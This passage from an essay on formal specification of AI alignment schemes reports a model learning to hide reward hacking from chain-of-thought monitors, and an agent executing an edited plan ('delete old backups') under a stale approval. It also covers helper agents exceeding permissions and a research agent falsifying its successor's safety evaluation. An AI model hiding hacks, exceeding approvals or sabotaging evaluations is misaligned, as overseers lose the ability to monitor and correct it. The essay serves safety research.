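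They then checked two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked light-tailed in most of their tests, though one test using random text was ambiguous. They also searched for answers that the larger model would overrate. If an AI had given the best of these answers 1% of the time, its drift would have risen by about 13 and its average reward by only 0.03, so it could have gained almost nothing by exploiting this reward model.

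That is reassuring about those two models, but both are small by 2026 standards. Their errors are also probably related to usefulness, so light tails alone don't guarantee a good result. The theorem is still the most practical of the three because it gives developers something to measure and a simple precaution, since capping the reward rules out this failure.

### Training on a model's written reasoning

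In October 2026, Google reported a failure found by measuring a training run. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of misbehaviour. Google analysed an existing small training run to estimate what happens when this text is also graded during training.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs of hacking are proportional to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

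The run was not part of any production model. In a similar run without visible reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so grading the reasoning probably caused the model to stop mentioning them.

Lang and colleagues' model fits this case well if the reasoning is treated as the log. If training penalizes shortcuts that a grader sees in the reasoning, an AI model can avoid the penalty by not taking them or by not mentioning them, and not mentioning them may be easier. But developers didn't need the theorem to expect this. OpenAI had already shown in experiments that penalizing a model's reasoning can teach it to leave out incriminating thoughts, and had a policy against grading reasoning. Developers also couldn't have used the theorem to predict the size of the effect.

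OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally broken this policy in several released models, but its analyses found no clear loss in how well people could monitor the reasoning. Redwood Research, a safety organization, mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, but warned that the tests could have missed a rare effect, such as a model learning not to mention a misaligned goal. Anthropic made the same kind of mistake in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

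### Whether a specification would have exposed these mistakes

The intended property is easy to state exactly. If two attempts at a task have the same actions and the same answer, they must get the same reward, whatever reasoning the model wrote:

R(reasoning 1, output) = R(reasoning 2, output)

Specifying in writing whether graders may see a model's reasoning could have prevented one earlier incident. Redwood Research attributes the exposure of Claude Opus 4's reasoning to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid it. OpenAI, however, had a clear policy and still broke it. A model checker would presumably have found no fault in OpenAI's intended design, because no grader sees the reasoning in that design. The fault was a specification gap, meaning that the running system differed from the design.

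The exact property is more useful as a test of the real training code. Redwood Research suggests changing only the reasoning in random attempts and checking whether the reward changes. It also suggests having a person read 100 random samples of what the graders receive. If 8% of samples contain reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 do is about 0.02%. But an earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, and checking 100 random samples would catch an error that rare at most 1% of the time. A program that traces which data can reach each grader might do better, because it would not depend on drawing an affected sample.

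Redwood Research guesses that a reliable process for catching such errors would have taken Anthropic a couple of person-weeks to build. OpenAI found its own errors by running a new automatic detector over past training runs, which suggests the check is feasible at that scale.

A system that always satisfies the equation could still teach a model to hide its reasoning. Redwood Research notes that training on a model's answers can also change how it reasons, and that a new model may pick up misleading habits if developers train it on an older model's outputs. The equation covers only what the graders see, but developers want reasoning that reveals what the model is doing, which is much harder to define.

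## Which alignment proposals would gain, and which would not

Formal specification can add the most where informal review is least reliable. A 2026 experiment gives a rough idea of how reliable informal review is for AI safety proposals.

### How well people and AI models judge safety proposals

In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten safety researchers scored 135 short research proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers scoring each proposal. At first, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, overall agreement had not improved, but it was 68% for preferences they held with strong confidence.

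The final test consists of 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the rest did about as well as chance. Fable 5 reached 60% only at maximum reasoning effort, and at low effort it agreed 48% of the time.

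The 77% figure comes from unusually clear cases, so it overstates how often researchers agree about proposals in general. On the other hand, the researchers in *TASTE* worked quickly. A commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the published schedule supports this. They were also choosing the better of two planned experiments, which is a different task from looking for a flaw in an alignment scheme.

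The recorded discussions are more informative because Baig and colleagues classified why researchers disagreed. In 28% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, the text was confusing, or it was unclear how far the proposal answered the question. More exact writing might have prevented some of these disagreements. A formal specification would not have settled the disagreements in another 44% of cases, where researchers had different expectations about what would work or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

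AI models do much better when research has a measurable result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks that required designing a series of experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert's score with less than half the computing power. The two tests differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests another reason to formalize a proposal. Formalizing it turns part of the review into a task with a checkable answer, which an AI model is more likely to do well.

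### What the successful cases had in common

Formal analysis found serious flaws mostly in designs that worked in separate steps, so an analyst could list every possible next step. These designs usually involved several parties, none of whom could see everything. In Lowe's attack, Alice and Bob both follow the rules, and an analyst can see the flaw only by considering their two conversations together.

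The analysts could also state what they wanted in a sentence or two, such as "Bob never finishes a session with Alice that she did not start". Many of the flaws took only a few steps to show. Lowe's attack has eight events, and Zave showed that Chord can fail with a ring of two members. Short counterexamples take little computing power to find and are easy to confirm by hand. A tool has the greatest advantage over a reader in finding long ones, like the 35-step failure in DynamoDB, but they take more computing power to find.

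The most useful feature of formal analysis for alignment is probably the adversary. If an analyst treats an AI like a protocol's intruder, free to make any move the threat model permits, the result does not depend on what the AI learned in training. This makes schemes that are meant to work even if the AI is uncooperative good candidates for formal analysis. Formal analysis is poorly suited to a scheme that works only if the AI has acquired good values, because the analyst would have to assume that the AI has them, and that is what is in doubt.

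### An approval rule, worked through

Suppose a company allows its AI agent to carry out only plans that a person has approved. The company's software stores the text of one plan and a mark showing whether someone has approved it. There are four possible moves:

- **Propose:** the agent stores a new plan, which starts without a mark.
- **Approve:** a person marks the plan as approved.
- **Edit:** the agent changes the text, since many plans need small corrections.
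- **Execute:** the agent carries out the stored text, if the plan has a mark.

The property is that the agent never executes a text unless a person has approved that same text. A model checker would try the moves in every order and return a counterexample like this one:

| Move | Stored text | Approved? |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Back up the database | No |
| Approve | Back up the database | Yes |
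| Edit | Delete old backups, then back up the database | Yes |
| Execute | Delete old backups, then back up the database | Yes |

The agent may only have been trying to free some space, so it need not be hostile. The fault is in the rule, which doesn't specify whether a person approves the entry in the system or the text of that entry.

One repair is for the software to remove the mark whenever the agent edits the plan. A short proof then shows that, after a sequence of moves of any length, if a plan has a mark, a person has approved its current text. Proposing or editing a plan leaves it without a mark, approving it makes the claim true, and executing it changes neither the text nor the mark, so no move can make the claim false.

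In this proof, reading a plan and approving it are a single step. But the agent might edit the plan after a person reads it, and the person might then click "approve" on text they have never seen. Removing the approval mark doesn't help, because the plan had no mark yet when the agent edited it. It would be better to record the exact text that the person read and let the agent execute only that. The analyst would find this problem only by modelling reading and approval as separate steps. The proof for WPA2 did not reveal KRACK for a similar reason, because its model left out when a client installs a key.

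The repaired rule still allows the agent to execute an approved plan twice. If the plan is to pay a supplier, the company pays twice, even though a person approved every text the agent executed. A model checker would report no violation, because nobody has stated that one approval permits only one execution. Protocol analysts call the corresponding requirement injective agreement.

A careful reader could find all three problems without software. Finding such problems becomes harder as the company adds rules for plans that expire, need two approvers or pass to another agent. With ten possible moves, there are 100 million sequences of eight moves.

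### Permission and isolation rules

Rules about what agents may see and do meet the criteria best. Engineers already verify similar rules in ordinary software. Miranda notes that Amazon Web Services uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what.

For AI agents, gaps are most likely where several reasonable rules combine. For example, a company might limit what an agent can do but let it start helper agents, without specifying what permissions the helpers get. If helpers receive a standard set of permissions, they may be able to do things that the first agent cannot. Anyone writing a formal model has to decide which permissions a helper inherits, and a tool can then check whether any chain of helpers exceeds the original limits.

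Isolation also has an exact definition. Agent A cannot send information to agent B if nothing B can observe depends on what A does. This is stronger than a list of forbidden channels because it covers every channel in the model, including ones the designers did not recognize as channels.

The model may still leave out something that the real agents share, so analysts would need to test the running system as well, as with card payments. Even a perfect set of permissions does not guarantee that a permitted action is wise or that the person approving it understands it.

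### Debate and other chains of oversight

Debate has turns, several parties and an obvious adversary, the dishonest debater. The property is harder to state, because "the judge accepts only true answers" requires a definition of truth. The existing theorems treat each question as a computation with a fixed answer. This works for asking whether a program will finish within a million steps, but less well for asking whether a bridge will survive a storm, because an engineer first has to decide how detailed a simulation must be to deserve trust.

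Some of debate's practical rules have had less formal attention than its central theorems, and would be easier to check. For example, a 2020 rule lets a debater question a copy of the opponent, which must not see the later argument. An analyst could check whether any message or shared record would reveal that argument to the copy.

Other proposals for scalable oversight use a chain of AIs. People check a weak AI directly, use it to help them check a slightly stronger one, and so on. The argument for such a chain depends on the claim that, at every step, an honest AI can help people tell whether the next one is honest.

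Writing that claim exactly requires defining what "honest" covers. People might establish that an AI is honest on the questions they tested, then rely on it for harder questions about its successor, which the test results would not justify. The chain also needs very reliable links. If each of ten links has an independent 95% chance of holding, the whole chain has only about a 60% chance. Raising that to 95% would require each link to be about 99.5% reliable.

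Formal work can expose these requirements but cannot show whether real AIs and judges meet them. More experiments are probably the best way to find out how much of a problem obfuscated arguments are.

### Shutdown objectives

Specialized tools add little to the study of shutdown objectives, which are mostly short formulas. The main gain comes from trying a formula on small cases before relying on it.

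Past failures provide a useful set of test cases:

- an AI that can press its own shutdown button;
- an AI with a mistaken belief about what people want;
- an AI that can gain resources by disabling the button;
- an outcome that nearly everyone would hate, which is what exposed the flaw in Harms's CAST formula.

In an afternoon, a researcher could write and run a short program that, for each case, lists every policy available to the AI and finds the one that scores highest under a new formula. Passing these tests would not show that the formula is safe, because they cover only the kinds of failure that someone has already found. The larger uncertainty is whether training would produce an AI that follows the formula.

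### Model specifications and constitutions

Developers also write long documents describing in ordinary English how their AI models should behave, and use them in training. OpenAI calls its document a model specification, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Neither is a formal specification, because the rules depend on words such as "harmful" and "respectful" that have no exact meaning.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for contradictions in such documents by testing models. They used AI models to write more than 410,000 requests that set one value against another. In one, a user asks for a paragraph, without caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Twelve models answered the requests, and another AI model scored how strongly each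 answer favoured each value.

The researchers then checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, using three AI models as judges. On requests where the five models gave similar answers, the judges found fault with all five answers 0.7% of the time. On requests where the answers differed most, this rose to 9.7%. If five different answers all seem to break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies the rules. Zhang and colleagues read examples from this group and found that some principles did conflict.

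The test can't prove that a particular pair of rules is contradictory, since a sixth answer might have satisfied both. The judges were also unreliable. Any two of them agreed about 70% of the time, when chance alone would have produced nearly 50%. Because the requests were designed to create conflicts, the percentages don't show how often conflicts arise in ordinary use.

A formal check would suit the parts of these documents that decide whose instructions take priority. Suppose instructions can come from the AI's developer, the business using it, the user or a document the AI is reading. Each source can request an action, forbid it or not mention it, which gives 81 combinations. A program could check whether the rules give exactly one answer for every combination, as an automatic checker did for the A-7 aircraft.

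Most of the document would gain much less. "Be honest" and "respect the user's wishes" conflict only in some cases, and people disagree about which ones. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict or are vague, the people and algorithms that rank a model's answers have to decide for themselves what the principles require. Someone formalizing those principles would have to make the same decisions in advance. The result would be more consistent, but it could repeat the same mistakes. Stress tests seem a better way to find such conflicts, and the developer can then decide which ones need a clearer rule.

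### Safety cases

Some AI developers now write safety arguments for their models, usually called safety cases. In 2025 Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It relies on debate to prevent the agent from sabotaging the research, and rests on four claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
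3. The agent will not become much less honest once the company starts using it.
4. The company can tolerate some errors in the agent's work.

Theorems about debate are mainly relevant to the second claim. Evidence for the other three has to come from measurements and from knowledge of how the company uses the agent.

A formal version could still reveal whether the claims fit together. For example, an agent that falsifies one result in a thousand is "mostly honest" on average, and a company might tolerate random errors at that rate. But if the agent can choose which result to falsify, it might choose the safety evaluation of its own successor. The argument therefore needs a limit on the harm from the worst errors, which an average error rate does not provide. A good reviewer might notice this without a formal version, and Graydon's survey of formal safety arguments found little evidence on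 whether formalization helps reviewers.

### Training on principles or character

Some developers try to give an AI good character by training it on written principles, examples of good conduct, or explanations of why certain conduct is right. This approach would gain the least from formal specification. It has no sequence of moves to search, and its success depends on how a network applies what it learned to situations outside its training, which no one can yet derive from a description of the training.

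Experiments are more useful here. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used during development, in longer simulated conversations, and on larger models. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The work did not require a formal definition of deception, although the results depend on how well the tests measure deception.

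Formal methods could help protect the experiment itself. The claim that a method works on an unseen test is meaningful only if no information about that test reached the agents beforehand. The absence of such leaks is a property of the software running the experiment, so a program could check for it.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want formal methods to do far more than find design errors. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof is the only way to keep very capable AI under control. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues described a general approach they called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model that describes how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the specification in that world model. The verifier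 could produce a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm.

Andrew Dickson objected in an August 2024 essay that a proof is about symbols, so it can guarantee something about the physical world only as far as the symbols describe that world correctly. He argued that the most serious dangers from AI involve human bodies, minds and societies, which nobody has modeled accurately enough. Even with a good model, people would need very detailed measurements of the starting conditions. Dickson did not expect AI to remove these obstacles in time to help.

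Omohundro replied that critics had reversed the claim. He and his colleagues meant that if a system really does guarantee a property, a proof of that property exists, and making the proof explicit has many benefits. They were not promising a proof of any safety property someone might want. He cited Gödel's completeness theorem in support, and argued that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident. He also pointed to current problems, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update that disabled computers around the world in 2024, and wrote that people can already describe the properties they want for many of them.

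The appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem is weaker than it sounds. Roughly, the theorem shows that if a conclusion is true in every situation that fits a set of assumptions, one can prove it from those assumptions. But a chemical plant might be safe only because of some fact about its valves that the engineers never wrote down, and then no proof of safety from their assumptions exists. Someone still has to find that fact and confirm it, which Dickson thought infeasible for the most serious dangers.

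Engineers could plausibly prove that the software in a DNA synthesis machine rejects every sequence on a list of dangerous ones. To prove that every other sequence is harmless, they would need a model of how any possible sequence could affect a living body. Omohundro's argument is strong for the first task and Dickson's for the second.

Finding errors in the design of an alignment scheme is much closer to the first task. A counterexample to the approval rule is useful even if nobody can model the world the agent acts in. So someone can accept all of Dickson's objections and still have good reason to write the rule formally.

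### What formal specification costs now

Until recently, the labour of writing proofs was a strong argument against formal methods. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. Smith (2026) writes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that such work had been too expensive for almost everyone.

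The seL4 proof shows that the kernel meets a detailed specification, which people had to write. The library proofs mainly show that a program doesn't crash, a property that is much the same for every program. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover particular test programs, inputs below 64 megabytes and a modelled computer. A library that returned a wrong answer without crashing could still pass.

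The developers of these libraries had also already done part of the specification work by writing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. While attempting the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

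Mathematics has also become easier to formalize. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write a complete Lean proof with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem's statement fits on one line, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries.

An alignment scheme usually has neither existing tests nor an agreed statement, so most of the remaining work is deciding what to specify. Specifying a scheme of a few pages should take far less time than the months specialists spent on the card-payment standard, perhaps days for something like the approval rule. But the people proposing a scheme may not have decided what it should guarantee.

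AI models can draft both the specification and the proof, but someone still has to judge whether the draft expresses what people want. Miranda believes that formal language could in principle express most of what people care about, even love, but suspects that machines may never be able to decide for people what they want. Either way, people will need to make some of these decisions before a proof can begin, such as how much delay they will accept in return for approving every plan, and which errors an AI may make without anyone's permission.
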